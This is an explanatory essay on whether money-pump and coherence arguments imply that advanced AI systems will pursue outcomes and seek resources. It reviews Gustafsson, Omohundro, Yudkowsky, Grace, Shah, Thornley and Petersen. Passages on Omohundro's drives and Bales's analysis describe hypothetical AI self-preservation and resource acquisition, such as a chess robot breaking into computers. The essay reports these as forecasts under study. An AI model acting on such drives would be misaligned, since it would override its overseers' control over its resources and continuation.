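# Does avoiding money pumps make an AI pursue outcomes, or only stop wasting resources?

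## The money-pump argument and what it is meant to show

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves the agent worse off in something it values and better off in nothing. Economists and philosophers have used such trades since the 1950s to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. In the late 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence began to use them to predict that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, and so will come to pursue outcomes in the world consistently and seek the money, energy and computing power they need to do so. Critics can accept that capable systems will stop losing resources for nothing, but they doubt that this shows much about what the systems ultimately want.

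In the usual example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. "Prefers" means only that the agent would choose one over the other, whether or not it has feelings about them. The agent has an apple and ten cents, and it will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana.

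| | Fruit held | Cents held |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | apple | 10 |
| After the first swap | cherry | 9 |
| After the second swap | banana | 8 |
| After the third swap | apple | 7 |

Each swap was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, but together the three cost the agent three cents and gained it nothing. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start again, and two more rounds would leave the agent with one cent. The trader is an exploiter, a party that offers trades to gain from flaws in another agent's preferences.

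Rules that are each sensible enough can together produce circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson traces the first money pump to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and the name to 1965. The victim in the 1955 example is an academic choosing among three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic chooses the higher rank when two posts differ by $500, and the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. The academic therefore prefers the full professorship to the associate, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full.

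An agent that knows all the offers beforehand can escape the simple version. It sees that the third swap would leave it where it started but poorer, so it stops after the first swap with the cherry, which it was willing to pay for. In *Money-Pump Arguments* Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In terms of fruit, the trader first asks the agent for one cent to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a banana for the apple, and if the agent refuses that too, a cherry for the apple. The agent reasons backwards. It would take the cherry at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. The opening offer is then a choice between keeping the apple for a cent and ending up with a banana, so the agent pays the cent. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers,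 but it foresees that it would accept the banana.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

An agent that pays to make a series of trades and ends up with what it started with has wasted its money. Money-pump arguments are meant to show something stronger, that an agent safe from all such losses must have preferences that fit the mathematical form of expected utility theory.

A utility is a number that represents how desirable an agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) gives an example. Someone offers you a coin toss in exchange for your apple, and you get one orange on heads or three plums on tails. If an apple has a utility of 1 for you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5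 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple has a utility of only 1, so you should trade. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each doesn't change your choices.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. It need not calculate anything. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that we can predict a system's behaviour if it acts as though it were maximising, whatever goes on inside it.

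Preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four conditions, the axioms of the theory. The axioms apply to prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. A sure thing is a prospect with only one possible outcome.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
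- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever third prospect takes up the remaining probability in both cases.

Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent. The theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s, links the axioms to the averages. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is some utility function u such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

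Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o under X. The fruit-swapper fails the test at once. Its apple would need a higher utility than its banana, its banana a higher one than its cherry, and its cherry a higher one than its apple, so the apple's number would have to exceed itself.

Money-pump arguments are separate from the theorem, which doesn't mention trades, exploiters or losses. There is one for each axiom, and the claim is that an agent violating the axiom would, in some situation, make choices that lead to a sure loss, meaning a loss by the agent's own preferences however events turn out. The fruit circle is the argument for transitivity.

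A money pump against people who violate independence has to involve chance, and *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 Arbital article by Yudkowsky, describes one. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Anyone with both preferences violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair preceded by a 90% chance of getting nothing. Suppose a switch determines which of the two long shots such a person will play, and it starts at the $1 million setting. The person pays a cent to move it to $5 million. A first die is then rolled, and nine times in ten the person gets nothing and has wasted the cent. One time in ten, the person now faces the first pair of options and pays another cent to move the switch back. In both cases, the person would have saved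 money by leaving the switch alone.

The case for continuity is weaker, as Gustafsson acknowledges. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, prefers either to sudden death, and will not accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. An exploiter could charge this person a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, then the same sum to remove a one-in-a-quadrillion risk, and so on. Paying may be foolish, but the person gets a lower risk of death for the money, so there is no sure loss. Bales thinks this gap is enough to refute the claim that money pumps support all four axioms, though he thinks a forecaster could still adopt continuity as a simplifying assumption. Completeness is disputed for other reasons, which concern how an agent may treat options it has already turned down.

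### From money pumps to a prediction about AI

Gustafsson's question is what rationality requires of an agent. The argument about AI borrows his kind of reasoning to forecast what engineers will build, or what their systems will turn into:

1. Capable systems will not accept sure losses, because someone (a designer, or the system itself) will find the flaws that lead to them and remove those flaws.
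2. A system that violates the axioms is open to sure losses, so capable systems will satisfy the axioms.
3. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, people can then describe these systems as expected-utility maximisers.
4. So the systems will pursue outcomes, and will seek the resources that those outcomes need.

Bales credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the first sketch of this argument and Yudkowsky with developing it, though he thinks Yudkowsky's own view is more qualified than the bare steps. The sketch appears in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, sets out the reasoning step by step. Omohundro defines a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. This can happen without an exploiter. An agent that prefers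 Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting its own time and fuel. Competitors in a market, and rival species in evolution, exploit only the flaws they happen to find. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for every flaw it might have, and would have reason to remove them all unless the repair took too many resources. Omohundro says the limit of this process is the rational agent of economics. He then argues that such a system would protect itself and acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

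Yudkowsky's 2015 article relies more on optimisation in general, meaning any process that keeps improving a system's performance. His agent spends $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley. Its programmers would notice the waste, a training process that rewards success would tend to remove it, and the agent might notice it too. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so he expects only that people will be unable to predict any large violation of coherence in a highly optimised system. He allows that some designs may be exceptions even to this.

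The strength of the pressure towards coherence is an open question. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace argues that a risk of loss changes an agent from within only if the agent can detect the flaw, the realistic chance of loss is big enough to matter, the prospect of loss moves the agent to become more coherent, and the agent can alter its own preferences. A designer with power over the system can meet most of these conditions in the agent's place. Bales is more doubtful, since protection against exploiters who never appear has no value and the effort could have gone into other abilities. He would weaken step 1 to the claim that the pressure makes systems somewhat more coherent, mostly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious danger.

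### The step in dispute

Even if these doubts are misplaced and the first three steps hold, the steps concern only how an agent's preferences fit together, while step 4 is about what the agent prefers.

A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot built to win as many games as possible against good players. Winning is its final aim. The robot also has a use for money, but only because buying chess books and hiring tutors help it win. Resources such as money, computing power and time are things an agent can spend, trade or lose, and can use for many different ends. If the robot paid for the same book three times, it would have less money to spend on winning. Correcting this fault would improve how it uses money without changing its final aim.

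The robot is also outcome-seeking, meaning it chooses its actions for the states of the world they bring about. Philosophers call such aims consequentialist. Omohundro gave the robot this aim at the start, so it did not come from avoiding money pumps. His 2008 lecture likewise opens by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. The argument gives a reason to expect such a system to pursue its goal more consistently and effectively, but much less reason to expect a system without such goals to acquire them. Inferring that a system has outcomes as its final aims because it does not lose resources for nothing requires a further premise. The theorem cannot supply that premise, since any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility given enough freedom in choosing the utility function.

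Yudkowsky says explicitly that his argument does not settle what an agent should want. His example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is circular preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom pizza, and he notes that at least six consistent rankings of the toppings would end the waste. The argument does not favour any one of them. In the 2015 article he also says that the taxi passenger is worse off only if we assume it has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy. Gustafsson similarly says that losing money is not irrational for an agent that does not prefer having more of it.

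The dispute involves three separate questions. One is whether the pressure to avoid sure losses changes an agent's final aims. Even in the simplest case it can change them a little, if the agent wants the fruits for their own sake, because breaking the circle means giving up at least one of the three preferences. That is a much smaller change than acquiring a new kind of aim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, expects reformed agents to resemble what they were before, with less internal conflict. She gives the example of an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. Under pressure, she thinks, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin.

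The pressure to avoid money pumps may affect only an agent's means, so that it keeps the same goals and gets more of what it wants for each dollar or hour. Grace's example of the balls fits this description quite well, but she does not find that reassuring. An agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that acts consistently, so she concludes that avoiding waste will usually make an agent more forceful in pursuing the goals it already has.

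Omohundro thought that better use of means could be dangerous even if final aims stayed the same, but he listed efficiency and acquisition as separate drives. Efficiency leads the chess robot to improve its search algorithm, while acquisition leads it to break into computers and rob banks. Both drives serve the same aim, and how much they differ in practice depends a good deal on how large that aim is. Bales notes that a utility function that adds one point for every game won, with no limit on where, when or how many, could plausibly give a system reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. A robot that wanted only to win one game this afternoon could be just as careful with its money while having far less reason to acquire more.

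## What an exploiter can take, and from which agents

The trader in the fruit example made three cents because five conditions held at once:

1. The agent had something it could hand over, in this case cents.
2. It preferred keeping its cents to losing them.
3. The trader had fruit to supply or withhold.
4. The agent's preferences were strong enough for it to pay to act on them.
5. The swaps brought the agent back to where it started, so its payments bought it nothing.

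Having no money doesn't protect the agent much, because the trader can ask for a bite of its apple instead. Gustafsson counts as a payment anything that leaves the agent's goods certainly worse in one respect it cares about and otherwise the same. An agent would be safe on this ground only if it had nothing to give up.

Not caring about money works better. An agent that doesn't care about keeping its cents will trade around the cycle of fruit as often as the trader likes. It ends up with the apple it started with and no money, but by its own preferences it is no worse off.

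A trader with no fruit cannot run the pump either. Bales gives the example of an AI system whose preferences about a rare mineral can be exploited only by someone able to obtain the mineral. The same limit applies even when the agent pays the trader to go away. The agent never gets a banana, but it pays only because it believes the trader could produce one.

Only one preference in the circle has to be strong enough that the agent would pay to act on it, as another of Gustafsson's examples shows. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. An exploiter could charge a cent to replace the one-lump cup with the three-lump cup, then offer the two-lump cup for free, then the one-lump cup for free, which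 leaves the drinker with the original cup and a cent poorer.

A money pump fails if the agent wouldn't pay even a cent to act on any preference in the cycle. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky replies that we should then imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent's preference must be worth some payment, however small. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a coin. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* disputes this because a physical procedure has to produce that chance. Thirty coin tosses can produce a chance of about one in a billion, but some probabilities are too small for any physical procedure to produce. A preference could therefore be too weak to justify even the smallest possible payment. An agent whose preferences were all this weak would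 be safe from money pumps, but it would also have almost nothing at stake.

Finally, an exploited agent has to end up where it started in everything it cares about, apart from having less money. Someone who pays for a ride on a Ferris wheel gets off where they got on, with less money, but they wanted the ride. Similarly, if the fruit-swapper enjoyed swapping, each cent it paid the trader would buy it entertainment.

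### Money, compute and time

In Gustafsson's version of the academic's story, a dean takes a $20 bribe each time the academic switches between the three contracts. After three switches, the academic has the original contract again and has paid the dean $60. The dean gains what the academic loses, so he has a reason to keep going.

An AI system can lose compute without anyone gaining it. Suppose a system has 100 hours on a server and three jobs that each take 30 hours. Changing jobs takes two hours, because the system has to unload one set of data and load another. Doing the jobs one after the other takes 94 hours, including two changes. But suppose the system prefers the first job to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and after every hour of work it switches to the job it prefers to the current one. In 100 hours it does 34 hours of work and spends the other 66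 changing jobs. No job gets more than 12 of the 30 hours it needs. If the system switched before doing any work on each job, this would be a pure money pump, because every round of three changes would use up six hours and leave the system where it began.

An agent can lose time in the same way. Gustafsson mentions a rule that can produce cyclic preferences even when the agent's tastes are ordinary. The agent compares two options on three criteria and prefers the one that does better on at least two. Suppose a self-driving delivery van applies this rule to three roads, ranked as follows.

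| | Motorway | Coast road | Hill road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Fuel | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safety | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The van prefers the motorway to the coast road for its speed and safety, the coast road to the hill road for speed and fuel, and the hill road to the motorway for fuel and safety. If it starts on the motorway, compares its road with one alternative at a time, and loses ten minutes with each change, it switches to the hill road, then to the coast road, and then back to the motorway, having lost half an hour.

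The van lost half an hour without anyone making it an offer. Yudkowsky answers the complaint that a penny paid to a trader has only moved from one person to another by pointing out that time spent going in circles is lost to everyone. The server can run any of the jobs and the van can take any of the roads, so both already have the options that an exploiter would otherwise have to offer them.

### Whose loss it is

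Whether any of these agents has lost something depends on what it wants. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah imagines a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Someone could empty the twitching robot's bank account without making it worse off, since the robot doesn't seem to prefer anything. Shah thinks it makes little sense to talk of exploiting such a system.

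The system's owner may still be worse off. If a system has no preference about its compute bill, it can waste thousands of dollars' worth of compute without being worse off by its own preferences. The company that pays the bill loses that money, so it has a reason to fix the system, but the reason comes from the company's preferences.

By contrast, if an agent's final aim is to have the largest possible bank balance, every cent it pays a trader sets back that aim.

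For most agents in these examples, money matters because of what it can buy. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, points out that if fruit is for sale, an agent that loses money can buy less fruit. In Yudkowsky's more serious example, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. For $10,000 he can train nurses to insert central lines hygienically, which will save an expected 100 lives. For $1 million he can buy a liver that will save one child. If an exploiter took $10,000 from Robert, the number of lives lost would depend on what he then gave up. If he cancelled the training, the expected loss would be 100 lives. If he instead made the least harmful cut, to spending that saves one life per $500,000, the expected loss would be a fiftieth of a life.

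An agent that cares about results can also lose resources without getting worse results. If its only task needs ten hours of compute and it has a hundred, it can waste ninety and still finish the task.

### Promises, votes, information and access

An exploiter can take anything an agent can hand over. This includes resources such as money, compute and time, as in these examples, but also promises, votes, information and access to the agent's accounts.

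An agent that trades with promises loses nothing until it keeps them. Suppose the fruit-swapper has no money and promises the trader an hour's work for each swap. After one round of three swaps, it owes three hours. A sensible trader would make this deal only with an agent that keeps its word, so reliable agents are the ones at risk. If the agent keeps its promises only because a good reputation is useful, it loses three hours. If keeping its word is one of its final aims, it will fail at that aim once further rounds leave it owing more hours than it has.

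An agent on a company board can trade away its vote on closing a factory only once, so the pump stops after one trade. If the agent cares what happens to the factory, losing that vote could still matter more to it than losing many cents.

An agent still has information after giving it to a trader, so revealing a secret is a loss only if the agent would prefer the trader not to know it. That loss is usually permanent, whereas the agent can earn back a cent.

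Access is the most dangerous thing for an agent to trade away, because whoever holds it can take other things without offering more trades. Someone with access to the agent's code could even rewrite its final aims, which they could not do by swapping fruit with it.

But an exploiter can take no more in each swap than the swap is worth to the agent. An agent that would pay a cent to have an apple instead of a banana won't hand over its password for the apple, if it knows what the password is worth. The exploiter can take more by repeating the swap, but only if it can take what it wants in small pieces, such as cents or access to one file at a time. It can't get a password that opens everything at once this way.

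An agent that trades a valuable password for a banana has probably misjudged its value or believed a lie. Gustafsson wouldn't count this as a money pump, because a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. Bales observes that people usually take advantage of one another through false information, threats or economic power, and that coherent preferences don't protect against these. The claim that only resources are at risk is therefore roughly right for money pumps but wrong for exploitation in general.

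### Preferences that traders rarely reach

Many preferences concern things that no trader can supply or withhold. Suppose an agent has circular preferences about what should grow on a certain hill in the year 3000: it prefers oak to pine, pine to birch, and birch to oak. No trader today can deliver that forest. But a trader could sell saplings today, and the agent might pay to swap its oak saplings for birch, so a trader can exploit the preference to the extent that present goods affect the forest. The agent could also waste effort without any trader, by digging up one kind of tree to plant the next. As long as it can't influence the forest, however, changing its mind uses up only the time it spends thinking.

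Preferences about the agent's own conduct are hard to exploit for another reason. If an agent prefers telling the truth to lying, a trader cannot sell it the act of telling the truth. The trader can offer money for a lie, but an agent that always refuses gives up only that money. Someone who controls the agent's circumstances has more power over it. If the agent had circular preferences among three duties, an employer who assigns those duties could charge it for each change.

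Other preferences concern things that nobody can change. An agent with circular preferences about how an ancient battle should have ended will never lose anything because of them. In her AI Impacts article, Grace writes that the pressure towards coherence applies only to preferences that an agent's own choices might thwart, which excludes preferences like these.

Exploitation therefore puts the most pressure on preferences among things that agents can trade or switch between every day, and even there real exploiters may be rare. A system that nobody can exploit in a market could still have quite inconsistent preferences about the far future.

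### Paying a penny to avoid ever smaller risks

Trade can also reach a preference without producing a sure loss, as with the person who would not risk death for a second candy bar. Bales works through this kind of continuity violation in general terms, with a penny as the payment. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but it will always take B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Suppose that A minus a penny, written A⁻, is still better than B. Then, with ≻ meaning that the agent prefers what stands on the left,

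A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C, for every probability q between 0 and 1.

An agent that starts with the gamble will therefore pay a penny to have A for certain, however small the risk of C. If the risk is one in a million, that works out to £10,000 for each C it can expect to avoid, and if the risk is one in a trillion, £10 billion. The agent is still not certain to lose by paying, because it gains whenever the gamble would have ended in C.

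Bales also doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid paying in this way. He imagines a system designed to promote wellbeing that treats suffering as worse in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might give infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it, however small. The system still wouldn't be easy to exploit. If a stranger offered it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more towards the same end elsewhere.

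Gustafsson is less forgiving of such an agent, because an exploiter can collect a fixed sum from it with only a tiny risk of having to give anything in return. He finds it compelling that a rational agent would not allow this. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against sure losses, and that an infinite difference in how much the agent values two outcomes might justify its behaviour.

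Gustafsson cites a rule called stochastic leximin, under which an agent first minimises the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break ties. If the agent can rank all the final outcomes consistently, its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. No series of trades, however clever, can pump this agent into a sure loss.

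## Ways to stop the loss without changing what one wants

The fruit-swapper still has circular preferences, and it has just paid three cents to get its own apple back. It has at least four ways to stop losing money like this, and only one requires it to change its preferences.

| Repair | What the agent does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder its preferences | Stops preferring cherries to apples, and refuses the first swap | A preference, and a final aim if it wants the fruit for its own sake |
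| Look ahead | Takes the cherry, and refuses the second swap | Its conduct in trading |
| Keep to a plan | Decides at the start to refuse every swap, and does so | Its conduct, unless it comes to value the plan itself |
| Look back | Refuses any swap that would return a fruit it once held and leave it with less money | Its conduct, unless it comes to value the rule itself |

Reordering removes the circle, but the other three repairs leave it in place, so a trader may find a way round them. A trader can get round foresight by offering to leave for a cent before making the other offers. Earlier pumps against foresight relied on the agent continuing to trust its own good sense even after a choice that no sensible agent would make. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this by using offers where each move that backward reasoning recommends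 ends the trading. Gustafsson also extends the scheme until an agent with circular preferences and perfect foresight pays over $1,000,000 to keep something it could have kept for free.

An agent that plans to refuse every offer has a problem at the last one, when it can swap its apple for a cherry and still prefers the cherry. It could refuse anyway, which would leave its aims unchanged, but Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational because the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. Or it could change its preference when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer prefers the cherry. This is the same as reordering, and he counts it in favor of the money-pump argument, since the agent had to give up its old preferences to avoid the pump.

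The agent could also make itself unable to accept the trade. Gustafsson objects that people who make a plan can still break it, and that a way of binding oneself is an extra option, which the original problem didn't include and which could lose the agent more than it saves. His first objection has less force for software, because a programmer can block the trade. Finally, the agent could come to care about keeping its plans, which would give it a history-based preference, meaning one that depends on earlier events as well as the final outcome.

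Looking back limits this agent's losses, but whatever fruit it holds, it would still pay to swap it for another. If it refuses the third swap, it has a banana and eight cents, and it prefers the apple and ten cents it started with. If it stops one swap earlier, it has a cherry and nine cents, which it prefers to its starting position, but it would rather have the banana on offer.

### An agent that cannot rank two options

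Rules of conduct work much better for an agent whose preferences have gaps instead of cycles. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), gives the example of an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, but it isn't indifferent between them. If it were, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg, and it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills, by contrast, will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. Thornley calls the agent's attitude to the egg and the album a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom rules out.

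Some readers of the post doubted that a capable AI would have gaps in its preferences. Others suggested that it might, because ranking everything would take too much computation, because it copied human values that have gaps, or because its developers trained it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade-offs it is offered.

The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg with a dollar less (A⁻), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent may accept, since it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers A⁻ for B, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the egg and a dollar poorer. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

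No utility function can describe this agent. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains why, using pizza toppings as an example. If having no preference between two options meant assigning them equal utility, A would have the same utility as B, and B the same utility as A⁻. A and A⁻ would then have equal utility, but the agent prefers A to A⁻.

The pump works only if the agent makes both swaps, and its preferences don't require it to make either. Thornley proposes a backward-looking rule under which an agent that has turned down some option X will not later choose anything it likes less than X. When the agent swapped the egg (A) for the album (B), it turned down A. It likes A⁻ less than A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred A⁻ to B.

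Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the rule forbade B because the agent had turned down a better option A, and the only alternative left was C, which the agent likes less than B. By transitivity, it would also like C less than A. Both remaining options would then be worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would not have turned A down.

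A reader found a case that the rule handles badly. An agent turns down X for a promising gamble and ends up with something very poor. The trader then offers it a slightly worse version of X, which it much prefers to what it now has, but the rule requires it to refuse. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about how its gambles turned out. He also concedes that an agent with false beliefs about future offers can still end up with less than it could have had. An agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake, and he blames the false belief in both cases.

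Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something one prefers to what one already holds. An agent following it keeps the egg and never loses the dollar. But Thornley points out that the agent also misses gains. If the trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the first swap and never gets the extra dollar.

If the look-back rule works, an agent can be safe from sure losses of this kind without being an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley examined the theorems that AI writers often cite and that seem to rule this out. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are not about exploitation, and Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss,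 but these arguments put no limits on the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem shows that an agent avoids inferior policies only if it maximises expected utility, but the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Several readers thought his title was unfair because these are real theorems and, in some sense, about coherence. One critic tried to supply the missing result by offering to swap incomparable goods in whichever direction completed a pump, reasoning that an agent with no preference wouldn't object. Another reader answered that an indifferent agent wouldn't object, but an agent with a preference gap might. The look-back agent, for example, objects to the second swap.

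### Whether past choices should count

Gustafsson would not accept this defence. In his money pumps, he assumes that only the options still ahead of an agent bear on whether its choice is rational. By the second swap the egg is gone, so its loss doesn't count. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so neither choice can be irrational at that point. But an agent that makes both swaps ends up with the egg less a dollar when it could have kept the egg, which he does think irrational. He concludes that the mistake must be the first swap, because an agent shouldn't give up an egg when it might go on to choose the same egg less a dollar.

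From this demand for caution he builds a pump that the agent cannot escape. The agent starts with the egg and knows that it will get four offers in turn, with the trading over as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the last offer, the agent might accept or refuse, because it has no preference between the egg and the album minus $1. If it refuses the third offer, it therefore risks paying $1 for an album it could have had for free, so a cautious agent accepts. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again the agent might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it therefore risks paying $2 for the egg, so it accepts and pays $1. It could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

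The look-back rule also blocks this pump. An agent that has turned down the album won't later accept the album minus a dollar, and one that has refused to pay $1 for its egg won't later pay $2 for it. The agent can safely refuse at every step, so it has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He admits that if rationality required this policy, the argument for completeness would fail, but he can't see what would be irrational about departing from a plan one doesn't prefer to keep. He may be right, but predicting an AI's behaviour depends on whether the system will keep to its plan, not on whether it would be irrational to depart. An engineer can give the system a record of what it has turned down and a rule for using that record to keep to its plan. Thornley argues similarly that using the argument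 as a forecast requires assuming that advanced systems won't take their past choices into account, and that one system with a look-back rule would be a counterexample.

Economists had argued about the same assumption much earlier, in debates about risk. In 1989 Mark Machina defended people who violate the independence axiom by arguing that an agent may care about risks it has already borne. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss she gives it to the winner, though she would want to toss again if only the future mattered to her.

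Machina's point also stops the pump with the switch and the dice, in which the victim pays one cent to move the switch and, after surviving the first die, another to move it back. Someone who reasons as Machina suggests still counts the 90% risk of nothing, even after surviving it. They are still choosing between a 9% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of $1 million, as they were at the start, so they leave the switch alone, having paid one cent for a gamble they wanted.

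Peter Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* starts from the opposite assumption, that an agent's choices depend only on the consequences it can still reach. Such an agent acts in the later part of a problem as it would if the problem had begun there. From this Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If continuity is added, the agent maximises expected utility. The derivation doesn't rely on a trader or on losses, but it can't be used against Machina's mother or the look-back agent, because both reject its starting assumption.

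One could try to accommodate choices that depend on the past by counting the past as part of the outcome. "The egg less a dollar, when I could have kept the egg" would then be a different outcome from "the egg less a dollar". Gustafsson warns that if all such distinctions are allowed, every apparent inconsistency disappears, because the agent can always say that the second apple was a different kind from the first. He therefore distinguishes two outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. His money pumps depend on that judgement about rational preferences as much as on the trades.

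### Is the look-back rule a new preference?

If the agent refuses A⁻ because it dislikes having been pumped, it has acquired a history-based preference. Its preferences are unchanged if it uses the rule only to choose between options they leave open. The agent behaves the same way in the trades so far in either case, but its behavior could differ if the album burned after the first swap and it had to choose between the egg less a dollar and nothing. Taking the egg would show that it was using the rule only where its preferences gave no answer. If it took nothing because it had once turned down the whole egg, it would value the rule for its own sake and would have gained a side constraint, a rule about its own conduct that it won't trade against results.

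A reader of Thornley's post suggested a procedure that produces the first kind of agent. The agent first discards the options its preferences rule out, then applies the look-back rule only to those that remain. Because the rule comes second, it can never override a preference, so it changes only the agent's conduct.

Another worry is that the agent's past choices will gradually make it act as if it had the missing preferences. Once the agent has chosen an egg over an album, it must also refuse a slightly worse album, as though it preferred the egg to that one. It can still be undecided between the egg and an album as good as the first or better. But a reply in the same discussion concedes that after enough varied choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Bales is more concerned with predicting how AI systems will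 behave than with how they decide, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) studies how far this process can go. It adapts a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Under Petersen's rule, the agent discards any plan still open to it that it likes less than another, along with any that it regards as equal to a discarded one. From the rest, it picks a plan that was not already worse than one of the others at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. Unlike Wentworth's cautious trader, it would never end up with the plain egg, only with the album or with the egg plus a dollar.

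Petersen also argues that if the agent knows what choices it may face, following the rule fills none of the gaps in its preferences. If it meets options it had never considered, some gaps may close in practice, but others can remain. Suppose the agent can rank eggs against eggs and albums against albums, but no egg against any album. However many choices it faces, it remains free to choose either the best egg or the best album.

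In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the start, perhaps arbitrarily, and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan. The article's example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. Petersen replies that walking to the hay doesn't show that the mule prefers it. A mule that preferred hay would choose it again if offered the same choice tomorrow, but this one might go to the water.

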